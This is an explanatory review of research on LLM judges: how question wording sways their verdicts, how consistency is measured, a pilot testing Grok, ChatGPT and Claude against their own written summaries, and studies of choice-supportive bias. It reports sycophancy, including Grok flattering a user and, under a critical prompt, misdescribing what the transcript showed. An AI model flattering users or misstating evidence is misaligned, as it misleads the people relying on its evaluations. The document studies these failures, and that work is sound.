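# Does committing a model to a written verdict stabilize its later judgments?

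## What it means to commit a model to a verdict, and how consistency is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes an answer one word at a time, computing how probable each possible next word is given the text so far and then picking one. Companies and researchers use these models as judges. An LLM judge may decide which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a comment is toxic, whether an answer is true, or how well a person reasoned in a conversation. People use its verdicts to rank AI products and review safety, so it matters whether the same material would get the same verdict twice.

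A model asked to judge the same material again often would not give the same verdict, and rewording the question can be enough to change it. One proposed remedy, similar to common advice for human assessors, is to have the model write down its conclusion first and then include that text with every later question. How much this can help depends on how writing down a conclusion affects the model.

### What a model keeps between questions

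The context is all the text that a model reads before it produces its next answer. In a fresh session it holds nothing from earlier exchanges, and an ordinary chat model has no separate private memory. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examined the places where a model might keep information between turns. The weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. The transcript grows, and the software feeds it back to the model at every turn. The hardware also caches intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but these follow entirely from the weights and the text so far, so the cache adds no information. If a model "decides" something without writing it down, it therefore has no record of that decision in later turns.

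They showed the consequence with Bulls-and-Cows, a game in which one player picks a secret five-digit number and scores the other's guesses. In each of five games, ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have chosen a number but later contradicted its own scoring, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns.

A written verdict is more text for the model to condition on. Once the verdict is in the context, the model's answer comes from the probability distribution p(answer | wording, evidence, verdict) instead of p(answer | wording, evidence). The verdict may shift the distribution a lot or hardly at all, and nothing in how the model works forces its later answers to agree with the verdict.

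A model's judgments are inconsistent because it works out each one anew, and the wording of the question affects the result. Lack of memory alone does not explain the inconsistency, since a pocket calculator also keeps nothing between calculations and still gives the same answer to the same sum.

A model can commit itself in writing in three ways:

- **Reasoning before the answer.** The model writes out its steps and a conclusion in a scratchpad (also called chain of thought), then answers, all within one response. The scratchpad may not last. As Kocakir and Ugurdag note, many systems discard it after each turn, though newer interfaces from OpenAI and Anthropic can keep it.
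- **A stated verdict kept in view.** The model gives its conclusion as an answer, and that answer stays in the conversation, or an experimenter pastes it into a new one.
- **A memory note.** Software saves text from one session and places it in the context of a later one, usually without the material that the text was about. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a prompt template of this kind, in which the notes appear as a block of text under an instruction to avoid contradicting earlier turns. With such an instruction present, a model that sticks to its note may simply be following orders.

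### Four arrangements and what they can show

An experimenter can test the remedy by including or omitting the evidence and, independently, the written verdict, which gives four conditions.

| Arrangement | Context, besides the question | What the spread of answers across wordings measures |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The material | How far wording sways a judgment made from scratch |
| Evidence plus verdict | The material and the written verdict | How far wording sways a model that can either keep its verdict or re-examine the material |
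| Verdict only | The written verdict | How far wording sways the reading of a summary |
| Neither | Nothing | How far wording dictates the answer unaided |

The cleanest test compares a model's answers when it sees only the evidence with its answers when it also sees its earlier verdict, because nothing else changes. If the answers are steadier with the verdict, its text is influencing them. This comparison doesn't show whether it matters that the model wrote the verdict itself, since any score or label shown to a judge may influence its answer, an effect known as anchoring. Distinguishing anchoring from an effect of the model's own authorship requires a further condition, in which the verdict comes from another source.

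The difference between evidence only and verdict only is harder to interpret because the second condition both adds a verdict and removes the evidence. Removing the evidence may itself make scores steadier, since a short summary gives the model less to select from when it answers a slanted question than a long transcript does. It may also make scores less steady, because the facts that supported them are gone. A third condition with both evidence and verdict helps separate these effects. If answers are steady with the verdict alone but vary again when the evidence is restored, the steadiness came from removing the evidence.

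The fourth arrangement, an empty context, provides a baseline. A model asked for a harsh evaluation of nobody in particular may well give a low score anyway. If scores vary as much across wordings with a written verdict as they do with an empty context, the verdict has not stabilized the model's judgments.

The model has to see the same written verdict with every later question, or differences between verdicts will look like effects of question wording. The wording of the question that produced the first verdict also matters. If it was flattering, the written verdict carries that flattery into the later judgments.

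### Mirrored questions

A leading request such as "Be maximally critical" asks for a slant, so a model that lowers its score in response has arguably done as it was told. An equivalent rewording, by contrast, leaves the correct answer the same or reverses it in a known way, so a change in the model's underlying judgment is an error. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change on yes-no questions. Many models said "Yes" more often when the question contained a phrase that seeks agreement, but the models were also particularly vulnerable to antonym substitution, which doesn't ask for a slant.

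*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of equivalent rewording on LLM judges. The study gave 14 judges mirrored questions in separate queries, such as "is this text toxic?" and "is this text non-toxic?" A coherent judge that says yes to one must say no to the other. The tasks were judging toxicity (1,000 texts), truthfulness (1,000 answers), grammatical correctness (1,000 sentences) and jailbreak success, meaning whether a chatbot's reply gives usable help toward a forbidden goal (300 replies). Where a model allowed it, the study set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero.

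All 14 judges contradicted themselves on some items. Averaged over the four tasks, the contradiction rate ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B, with GPT-5 at 5.77% and Llama 3.1 8B at 23.69%. Larger models within a family tended to contradict themselves less, though the rate didn't fall steadily with size. Qwen 2.5 14B's rate also differed widely between tasks, at 4.3% of the grammar items and 70.9% of the toxicity items.

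Every prompt in this experiment required a one-sentence rationale before the answer, but this did not prevent the contradictions, and the rationales sometimes contradicted each other too. GPT-5 answered yes when asked whether a reply about a video game glorifying violence against civilians gives concrete guidance, citing specific design elements. It also answered yes to the mirrored question, whether the same reply avoids concrete guidance, because the description was only high-level. The two questions ran in separate sessions, so GPT-5 had each rationale in context for its own answer but not for the other.

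The problem extends beyond negation. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words, using nine variants of each question, some of which only reversed the order of the answer choices. The judgment stayed the same across all nine variants in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model.

### Does the judgment change, or only the answer?

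A contradiction rate of 66% is worse than chance. A judge that answered mirrored questions at random would contradict itself half the time, and doing worse requires a consistent bias, such as answering "No" whatever the question. Hwang and colleagues found roughly this bias in Qwen 2.5 3B, which contradicted itself on 59.5% of items. Such a bias produces contradictions even when the model's judgment of the material hasn't changed.

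In a plain yes-no question, the verdict, the answer word and the printed position of that word all coincide, so flipping the question cannot show which of them changed the answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) therefore separately varied the wording ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the options, and which label stood for which option. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials using twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The largest apparent yes-no biases were almost entirely effects of word and position.

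The problem remains, because several of the newest models showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a small plain contrast between flipped questions (−0.08), even though it had a pull of +0.42 toward one verdict, whatever word or label expressed it. A mirrored-question test can thus overstate how much a judgment changes or miss a real bias.

Huang also let the models state their decision in free text, which a separate model classified. The results agreed well with a graded scale without a yes-no format (median correlation 0.87). So the models do seem to have a fairly stable stance to measure, at least on familiar dilemmas.

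Evidence from inside the models fits with this. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a simple linear predictor to the internal activity of open models, after removing the directions that encode how the answer must be expressed. On items where negating the question had changed the model's verdict, the predictor still identified the original yes-no verdict from activity under the negated question, with a score of 0.953, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models were small by current standards (7 to 32 billion parameters), and every judgment had only two possible answers.

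If part of the inconsistency comes from converting a stable assessment into "yes" or "no", a written verdict in plain prose could preserve the assessment. But later yes-or-no questions would still require the same unreliable conversion.

### Flip rate and its baseline

The simplest measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two conditions. For mirrored questions, one answer is reversed before the two are compared.

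A flip rate means little without a second number, the rate at which verdicts change when nobody changes anything. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average 13.6% of the trials went against the model's own majority verdict. (Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate, which is a narrower use of the term. On a question where 14% of trials dissent and there are only two outcomes, two runs picked at random disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.)

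Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable verdicts on commercial services. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reran GPT-4.1 as a judge on about 500 prompts, with the same instructions, at temperature zero, on the same day. The average score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports four small open models for which repeating the identical query changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the order of the two candidate answers changed between 19 and 47. If a manipulation flipped 25% of verdicts, that would be only slightly more than rerunning alone produced in Yorke's experiment, but in the other study the manipulation would account for all of it.

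Yorke's remedy is to subtract. If D(a, b) is the flip rate between two set-ups a and b, the excess is

D(a, b) − ½ [D(a, a) + D(b, b)],

where D(a, a) is the flip rate between two runs of the same set-up. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed, but the two set-ups' own reruns changed 21.2% and 19.3%, which leaves an excess of 6.7 points. Both reruns are necessary, since a judge that gave only its verdict, with no reasoning, changed its outcomes far less on repetition (5.6%) than one that reasoned first.

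Rewording a question still affects a model's answers after accounting for how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated, though the effect is smaller. Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts and found 0.8% disagreement, compared with 5.69% between mirrored questions. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared paraphrases with repeated samples of one wording, using four models and three sets of questions. Answers disagreed more across paraphrases in 11 of the 12 combinations. One of the wider gaps was for Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where disagreement was 17.2% across paraphrases and 6.6% across repeated samples.

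Flip rates also depend heavily on the items. In Yorke's reruns, the outcome changed for 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties, compared with only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Huang found the same pattern for yes-no bias, which was largest near a model's point of indifference and disappeared on dilemmas where the model had a firm preference. A written verdict will look unnecessary if it is tested on easy cases, so comparisons have to use the same items throughout.

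### Eta squared and the noise in it

When the judge gives scores instead of verdicts, one can ask what share of their variance the wording accounts for. This is eta squared (η²), the measure that Corbinuw, in *How Grok's flattery offended me and how that led to a pilot*, used to compare evidence only with verdict only. For k wordings and n scores in all,

η² = (variation between the wordings' average scores) / (total variation of the scores),

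where "variation" means the sum of squared distances from the overall average, and each wording's average counts once for every score behind it. A value of 0 means that all wordings have the same average, and 1 that scores never differ within a wording.

Even if a judge ignores the wording, η² will be above 0 on average, because the average scores for different wordings will differ by chance. The n scores can vary around their overall average in n − 1 independent directions, and k − 1 of these are differences between wordings. Noise spreads evenly over all the directions, so the expected η² is (k − 1)/(n − 1). For ten wordings asked twice each, that is 9/19, or about 0.47, and if the noise follows a bell curve, one such experiment in twenty will exceed 0.73. Asking each wording ten times lowers the expected value to 9/99, or about 0.09. With only one score per wording, η² is 1 unless all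 the scores are equal.

A standard correction subtracts the expected value and rescales: (η² − e)/(1 − e), with e = (k − 1)/(n − 1). For ten wordings asked twice each (k = 10, n = 20), an observed 0.70 becomes 0.43. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency could serve as a training signal for philosophical competence, similarly corrects the squared difference between two average scores. Sampling noise inflates this measure, so he subtracts the noise's contribution.

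Eta squared is also a ratio, so a written verdict can lower it without reducing the effect of wording. Suppose the variance between wordings is 4 and the variance within them is 1, so that η² is 0.8. If a written verdict makes the scores noisier and raises the variance within wordings to 4, η² drops to 0.5 even though the variance between wordings is still 4. Eta squared can also be high when wording has little effect. A judge that always gives 7.0 under one wording and 7.1 under another has an η² of 1, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

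### Steady and wrong

Neither measure shows whether the judge is right. On a set of toxic comments, a judge that labels every comment non-toxic, however the question is worded, would have a flip rate and an accuracy of zero.

Some judges in use are consistent but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agreed with themselves almost perfectly on repetition (above 0.95) but markedly favoured answers because of their position. A written verdict could easily make consistent errors more common, because a model that keeps to a mistaken first conclusion improves on every measure of consistency while remaining wrong.

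Oesterheld tested whether consistent judges are also more accurate, using 32 models that rated critiques of arguments and slightly reworded copies of the same critiques. He divided each model's inconsistency by the overall variance of its ratings, because otherwise a judge that gives everything nearly the same rating would look consistent. With one extreme outlier removed, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.38, but GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, was among the most consistent.

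## A pilot that held models to their own written summary of a person

Corbinuw, a machinist at an aviation plant, tested the remedy directly in 2026 and described the results on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He had no research background, and this was his first structured experiment. It grew out of a long conversation about physics and philosophy with Grok, xAI's chatbot. When he asked Grok to evaluate his reasoning, it placed him in the top 0.5%. He didn't believe it and asked for an objective evaluation, and Grok called him ordinary. When he asked for a critical one, Grok described him, in his paraphrase, as a talentless nobody.

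The second and third verdicts came after he had asked for a different evaluation, so Grok may just have been responding to his persistence. To rule this out, Corbinuw devised a small test, ObserverBench, and ran it by hand from his phone. He tested Grok, ChatGPT and Claude on two dialogues, one philosophical and one about the workplace. He asked each model to evaluate the user in ten different wordings, each in a fresh session that contained the full dialogue and that one question.

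### How far the wording moved the evaluations

With the dialogue in view, wording accounted for 71% to 95% of the variance in scores (η² from 0.71 to 0.95). In the most striking example, Grok gave the philosophical dialogue 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it as a teacher would, and called it one of the strongest student dialogues it had seen. When asked to be maximally critical of it, Grok gave it 4 out of 10 and described "an educated dilettante" with no real interest in technical details.

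The second question asked for a lower score, and a request for harshness may justify a stricter standard. It doesn't justify the description, which misstated what was in the transcript. The dialogue contained a technical exchange about cosmology, in which the user discussed the radiation left over from the early universe and the formation of the first atomic nuclei. Grok had raised these topics itself.

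Corbinuw also gave the ten questions to two people, whose η² values were much lower, at 0.332 and 0.556. This comparison favours the people because someone who answers ten questions about one dialogue remembers the earlier answers, while each model started afresh for every question. The human raters were already close to the proposed remedy, since they had both the evidence and their first verdict in mind. A fairer comparison would put all ten questions to a model in one conversation.

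Six other people had earlier answered a five-question version on paper, and their scores did not all shift in the direction the wording suggested. One person gave a lower score under the flattering question than under the neutral one, while another's score moved 5 points in the flattering direction.

### The commitment test

In the second half of the pilot, each model wrote down its conclusion about the user. Corbinuw then removed the dialogue and asked the same ten questions, showing each model only its summary. The starting values he reports are those of the workplace dialogue, so the test evidently covered only that dialogue.

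| Model | η², philosophical dialogue | η², workplace dialogue | η², written summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.803 |
| ChatGPT | 0.852 | 0.712 | 0.845 |
| Claude | 0.808 | 0.950 | 0.632 |

Corbinuw concludes that, of the three models, only Claude became noticeably steadier in its evaluations, while ChatGPT became more sensitive to wording. He adds that Grok contradicted its own text on the same screen. He doesn't quote the passage, but the observation is useful because it doesn't depend on any statistic. It shows that a model can contradict its written verdict even when that verdict is in view and is the only evidence it has.

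### How much could be noise

Corbinuw does not say in his post how many times he asked each question, or how he grouped the questions to compute η². If he had asked each question once and counted each as a separate wording, every η² would be 1. He must therefore have repeated the questions or sorted them into groups, perhaps flattering, neutral and critical.

Two details suggest that the groups had no repeats. His script for rerunning the full test makes about 20 calls to a model, just enough for ten questions on each of two dialogues. He also says he could not compute η² for the five-question version because its groups were too small and unbalanced.

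If so, each η² is computed from ten scores. With k groups, noise alone would give an η² of (k − 1)/9 on average, and sometimes much more. The last column below is calculated for noise that follows a bell curve.

| Groups | Average η² from noise | Value that noise exceeds one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

Corbinuw notes that the models' effects are five to seven times an η² of 0.14, a conventional threshold for a large effect in social psychology. That threshold means little for so few scores. In *Investigating Confidence Intervals for Effect Sizes in One-Way ANOVA*, Abeykoonge (2026) simulated three groups of five scores with no real difference between them, and η² still averaged about 0.14.

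The wording effect in the first half of the pilot holds up under this check. Four of the six values that Corbinuw measured with the dialogue in view are clearly above 0.81, so noise is unlikely to explain them, even with five groups.

The human values are much less certain. *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size* (Okada, 2016) compares η² with its corrected form, epsilon squared. The first person's 0.332 becomes 0.00 after correction with four groups, and −0.20 with five. A share of variance can't be negative, but Okada advises reporting negative estimates as they are, because replacing them with zero inflates the average across studies. Wording may have had no effect on this person, or it may have had a moderate effect that ten scores are too few to detect.

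Correcting for noise does not shrink the changes in the commitment test. With five groups, Claude's drop from 0.950 to 0.632 becomes a drop from 0.91 to 0.34. But η² can vary a lot from one set of ten scores to the next. Suppose a model gives 8.5, 9 and 9.5 to three flattering questions, 6.5, 7, 7 and 7.5 to four neutral ones, and 4.5, 5 and 5.5 to three critical ones. Its η² is 0.94. If the middle critical score had been 8 instead of 5, η² would be 0.65. A single unusual answer could therefore produce nearly all of Claude's drop, and the changes for Grok and ChatGPT were less than half as large.

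### How η² can rise while the answers move less

More data alone would not settle the ChatGPT result, because η² is a ratio and can rise even when judgments become steadier. Suppose that, with the dialogue in view, the variance between wordings is 4 and the variance within them is 1, so η² is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If these variances fall to 0.5 and 0.05 with only the summary in view, η² rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91, even though the typical distance between a wording's average and the overall average falls from 2 points to about 0.7.

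η² rises if the variance within groups shrinks faster than the variance between them. This could easily have happened to ChatGPT, whose answers to similar questions may have become more alike once it had only a short summary to draw on. ChatGPT's reported values mean that the ratio of between-group to within-group variance rose from about 2.5 to about 5.5. That would happen if, for example, the between-group variance halved while the within-group variance fell to 23% of its former size. ChatGPT would then have become less sensitive to wording, the reverse of what Corbinuw concludes.

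Claude's result has the same ambiguity in the other direction. The ratio fell from 19 to about 1.7, either because wording affected Claude's scores less or because its answers to similarly worded questions became more erratic. Comparing the average score for each group of questions before and after would show which. Corbinuw has published the raw responses, so others can check this without rerunning the models.

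### What changed along with the verdict

The commitment test compares judgments Claude made from the dialogue alone with judgments it made from its written summary alone. Claude may have kept to its conclusion, or the summary may have left it too little material to support a very different one. The test has no condition in which Claude sees both the dialogue and the summary. That condition is the most relevant in practice, since an organisation that uses an LLM judge will often still have the evidence.

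The pilot also lacks the empty-context baseline, so some of the remaining variation may have come from questions that largely determine their own answers.

A lower η² is not clearly an improvement when the requests are leading, such as the flattering question and the maximally critical one. A model that gave 7 out of 10 to every question would look perfectly stable, but it would fail a user who had asked for a severe reading. Corbinuw could have avoided this problem with mirrored questions, asking in one session how strong the person's reasoning was and in another how weak it was, then checking whether the two scores matched.

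Each model also worked from its own summary. One summary may have contained a firm overall rating and another a list of interests, and a firm rating gives a model more to stay consistent with in later answers. The three outcomes may reflect differences between the summaries, and might not recur if each model wrote a new one. Giving every model the same three summaries in turn would separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the model.

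The scoring is also uncertain because Claude, one of the three models tested, turned some of the written evaluations into numbers. Corbinuw discloses this as a conflict of interest. Even without favouritism, an extractor that tended to give the same number to all evaluations with a similar tone would reduce the variation within groups and push η² up. Several people could extract the scores from the published responses, without knowing which question or model produced each one.

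### Whether this is sycophancy

Corbinuw suggests that the models have no stable assessment of the person, or at least none they can reliably use, and construct a new one to fit each question. He argues that this is different from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken belief. He describes sycophancy as changing a stated position under pressure, and his fresh sessions involved no pressure and, as far as he could tell, no position to change. He finds support in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which argues that language models have no fixed persona and simulate whatever the context calls for.

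The fresh sessions rule out pushback from the user, the obvious explanation for his original conversation with Grok, but not sycophancy, which can occur in a single prompt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. In some prompts they added a sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user liked the text and more negative feedback when the user disliked it, though they had given no earlier answer. Those assistants are now several generations old. More recently, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested for sycophancy with the pressure either in the same prompt as the question or in a second turn, after the model had answered.

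Corbinuw also argues that a sycophantic model would have softened its tone, whereas Grok invented a lack of interest that the transcript contradicts. But sycophancy can produce factual errors too. When Sharma and colleagues attributed famous poems to the wrong poets, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analyses, even though they could name the right poet when asked. The harshness of Grok's verdict doesn't count against sycophancy either, since the question had made clear that the user wanted a harsh one.

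Whether a model's behavior counts as sycophancy depends on the definition, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks that define it differently. One measures whether a model abandons a correct answer under rebuttal, which is close to Corbinuw's definition. Another measures excessive protection of the user's "face", meaning their desired self-image, which describes Grok's initial flattery well. Following an explicit instruction to be critical may not be sycophancy under any of the three.

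The scores are not enough to support the claim that the models have no stable assessment. One model might rate the person at about 7 every time, then add two points when the question invites praise and subtract three when it demands criticism. Another might form a new opinion for each question. Both could produce the same ten scores, and therefore the same η². The evidence from moral dilemmas and from models' internal activity, described in the previous section, suggests that simple judgments often rest on something fairly stable.

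Mirrored questions also produce contradictions, and they test Corbinuw's idea better because neither version openly asks for a favourable or unfavourable verdict. They still do not fully rule out sycophancy, since models tend to go along with the intent a question seems to imply, as Hwang and colleagues point out. Corbinuw may well be right that more than sycophancy is involved, but his questions cannot establish it.

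### Related studies and the lack of a replication

Nobody had published a replication of the pilot by early December 2026. The nearest larger study supports the first half of the pilot, the wording effect. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) tested models as judges of speakers in dialogue, using more than 3,000 items from nine domains. The models' verdicts on the same claim shifted depending on whether it was presented as a statement ("Is this statement correct?") or as a speaker's words ("Is this speaker correct?"). Neither question calls for praise or criticism, so this is better evidence of a wording effect than the pilot's contrast between a teacher's grade and a maximally critical review. But judging whether a claim is correct is a narrower task than evaluating a person's reasoning, and the comparison did not include a written verdict.

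Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) address the other gap, the lack of repeated measurements, in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* They scored users' states repeatedly to check whether an individual score is stable enough to interpret. The commitment test needs the same kind of check, both when the model sees the dialogue and when it sees the summary.

A proper repeat would be inexpensive. Asking ten questions ten times each under all four arrangements would take 400 calls per model for one dialogue. Adding summaries by the other models would require more calls, but a script can run them unattended. For now, the pilot's best-supported finding about written verdicts is that Grok contradicted its own summary. The differences between the three models are too uncertain to guide a choice among them.

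## Showing a model its own earlier answer

Corbinuw's pilot removed the dialogue when it introduced the written summary, so nobody can tell which change mattered. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison by keeping the question in view throughout and varying whether the model could also see its earlier answer. The team, from Google DeepMind and University College London, released the preprint in July 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026.

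### The two-turn experiment

The main model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the first turn, it chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and was right about three times in four.

The second prompt repeated the question and the model's reply, either intact ("My answer is b") or with "xx" in place of the letter. A message then presented advice from another language model and stated that model's accuracy, at one of six levels from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was replaced with "xx". The experimenters invented the adviser and set its answer and accuracy. The model then gave a final answer. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels make 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

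The experimenters also measured how confident the model was in each turn. They rescaled the probabilities it gave to the two letters so that, on a separate set of questions, they roughly matched how often the model was right. This measurement adds nothing to the model's context, whereas a person who has told an experimenter "I'm 80% sure" will remember saying it.

### Steadier answers and inflated confidence

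Showing the model its first answer made it change that answer much less often. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the model received opposing advice, showing the first answer lowered the rate from 85.0% to 39.2%.

To find out whether the model's confidence was justified, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with that of an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. If the observer starts with confidence c in an answer, and an adviser with accuracy a contradicts it, the new confidence should be

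c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

An observer who is 80% sure of an answer should drop to 63% if an adviser who is right 70% of the time says the opposite. With no advice, the observer should stay at 80%. The overconfidence score is the model's final confidence in its first choice minus this ideal confidence, averaged over all cases, so a negative score means underconfidence.

| Advice | Changes of mind, answer hidden | Changes of mind, answer shown | Overconfidence, answer hidden | Overconfidence, answer shown |
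|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 |

(The 12% follows from the other rates and the overall average.)

The row without advice best isolates the effect of a written verdict. When its first answer was hidden, the model changed its answer on about one question in eight, because of random sampling and small changes in the prompt. When the first answer was visible, the model never changed it, and its confidence rose by about 21 percentage points even though it had received no new information about the city. Because it kept every first answer, its accuracy stayed the same.

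Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to keep a choice and grow more confident in it because it is one's own. The term comes from research on people, who often become more confident in the option they picked and think less of the one they rejected.

It can be rational to give weight to one's earlier answer, for example when it came from an hour of careful work that one can't repeat. But Gemma produced its first answer in a single step, which it could repeat in the second turn with the same question and the same knowledge, so seeing its earlier letter gave it almost no new evidence. A verdict would deserve more weight if the model had reached it through long reasoning that the software then discarded.

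### Overreaction to contradiction

The score of −0.300 reflects a different error. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence in that answer 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the example above, confidence should fall from 80% to 63%, but a drop 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch answers. Agreeing advice had nearly the right effect, at 1.1 times the prescribed amount.

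The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers show how much it overreacted. An ideal observer switches only when its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 77%, even when the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin flip. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the switching points were 92% and 96%.

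Showing the answer therefore had a mixed effect. Without advice, it pushed the model's confidence well above the ideal. Under opposing advice, it brought confidence closer to the ideal (0.086 instead of −0.300), because the boost from the visible answer offset much of the model's overreaction to the advice. After subtracting that boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still moved confidence twice as far as it should have. The two errors can't be relied on to cancel, since the balance depends on the model and the strength of the advice. Arguments that continue over several turns add further pressures.

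### What the control experiments exclude

To test whether the model was copying its earlier letter without considering the question again, the experimenters used a task it could do perfectly, choosing which of two two-digit numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, but its own correct answer in only 8.8%. If it had copied blindly, it would have kept both equally often.

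This rules out blind copying, but only on an easy task, where the model knew which number was even and had good reason to reject the planted letter. When it barely knew a city's latitude, it might still have relied on the visible letter instead of working out the answer. A stronger test would plant wrong answers in the latitude task and compare the results at each level of confidence.

Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights, since the first answer was in the context and the latitudes were not. To test this, the experimenters invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 city-latitude pairs in the prompt. When the first answer was also shown, the model had both the facts and its answer in context, as an LLM judge does when given both the evidence and its earlier verdict. It still changed its answer less often than when the first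 answer was hidden (17.2% against 33.2%). The preprint's main text reports no significant difference between the size of this effect and the original one, but a caption in the supplement reports a significant reduction. Either way, the bias doesn't depend on the answer being the only relevant text in the context.

The last control tested whether the effect was ordinary anchoring, in which any visible answer would have the same influence. The prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model changed its answer in 31.3% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for consistency with the model's own answers.

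That conclusion is plausible, but the new prompt changed more than the source of the answer. It also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's accuracy. A model may well give less weight to an answer with that warning. Adding the same warning to Gemma's own answer would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the source.

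In this control, "own" also has a narrow meaning, since a model can identify an answer as its own only from how the context presents it. The control varied the label. If the result holds up, an organisation could strengthen or weaken the effect of a written verdict just by changing the sentence that introduces it.

### Results for other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment with smaller samples on four more models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview received a harder version with latitudes that were closer together, which kept their accuracy near 78%.

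| Model | Changes of mind under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes of mind under opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o is the most informative case. When it received no advice, it changed its mind in 35.2% of trials with its earlier answer hidden but in only 0.7% with the answer visible. When it received opposing advice, showing the answer barely reduced changes of mind. A model's stability when unchallenged is a separate property from its stability under challenge, and neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

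With the model's earlier answer again hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 27B's confidence 3.4 times as far as it should have, and GPT-4o's 2.4 times as far. OpenAI's interface didn't reveal o1-preview's probabilities, so its confidence is unknown. The fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, changed its mind more often after agreeing advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%). It evidently couldn't use the advice sensibly, and the researchers didn't analyse it further.

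The bias also appears outside latitude questions. Seeing its first answer made Gemma 3 12B more confident on four-option factual questions, and a statistical model fitted to those answers also predicted Gemma's behavior on school mathematics problems. A separate study, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, tested 19 models in up to five scenarios adapted from experiments on people and found that models may recall or evaluate options in ways that favor their initial choice. Kumaran and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

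### Effects on a different question

So far the model has answered the same question twice, but a judge often has to answer related questions, and a verdict on one may affect the others. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong used six yes-or-no questions on each of 120 topics, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn as its answer to one question, then asked it another question about the same topic. In the main version, Armstrong prompted the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey.

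The measure is how far the earlier answer shifts the odds of a later "Yes". If ℓ is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" to the second question, the shift is

κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No").

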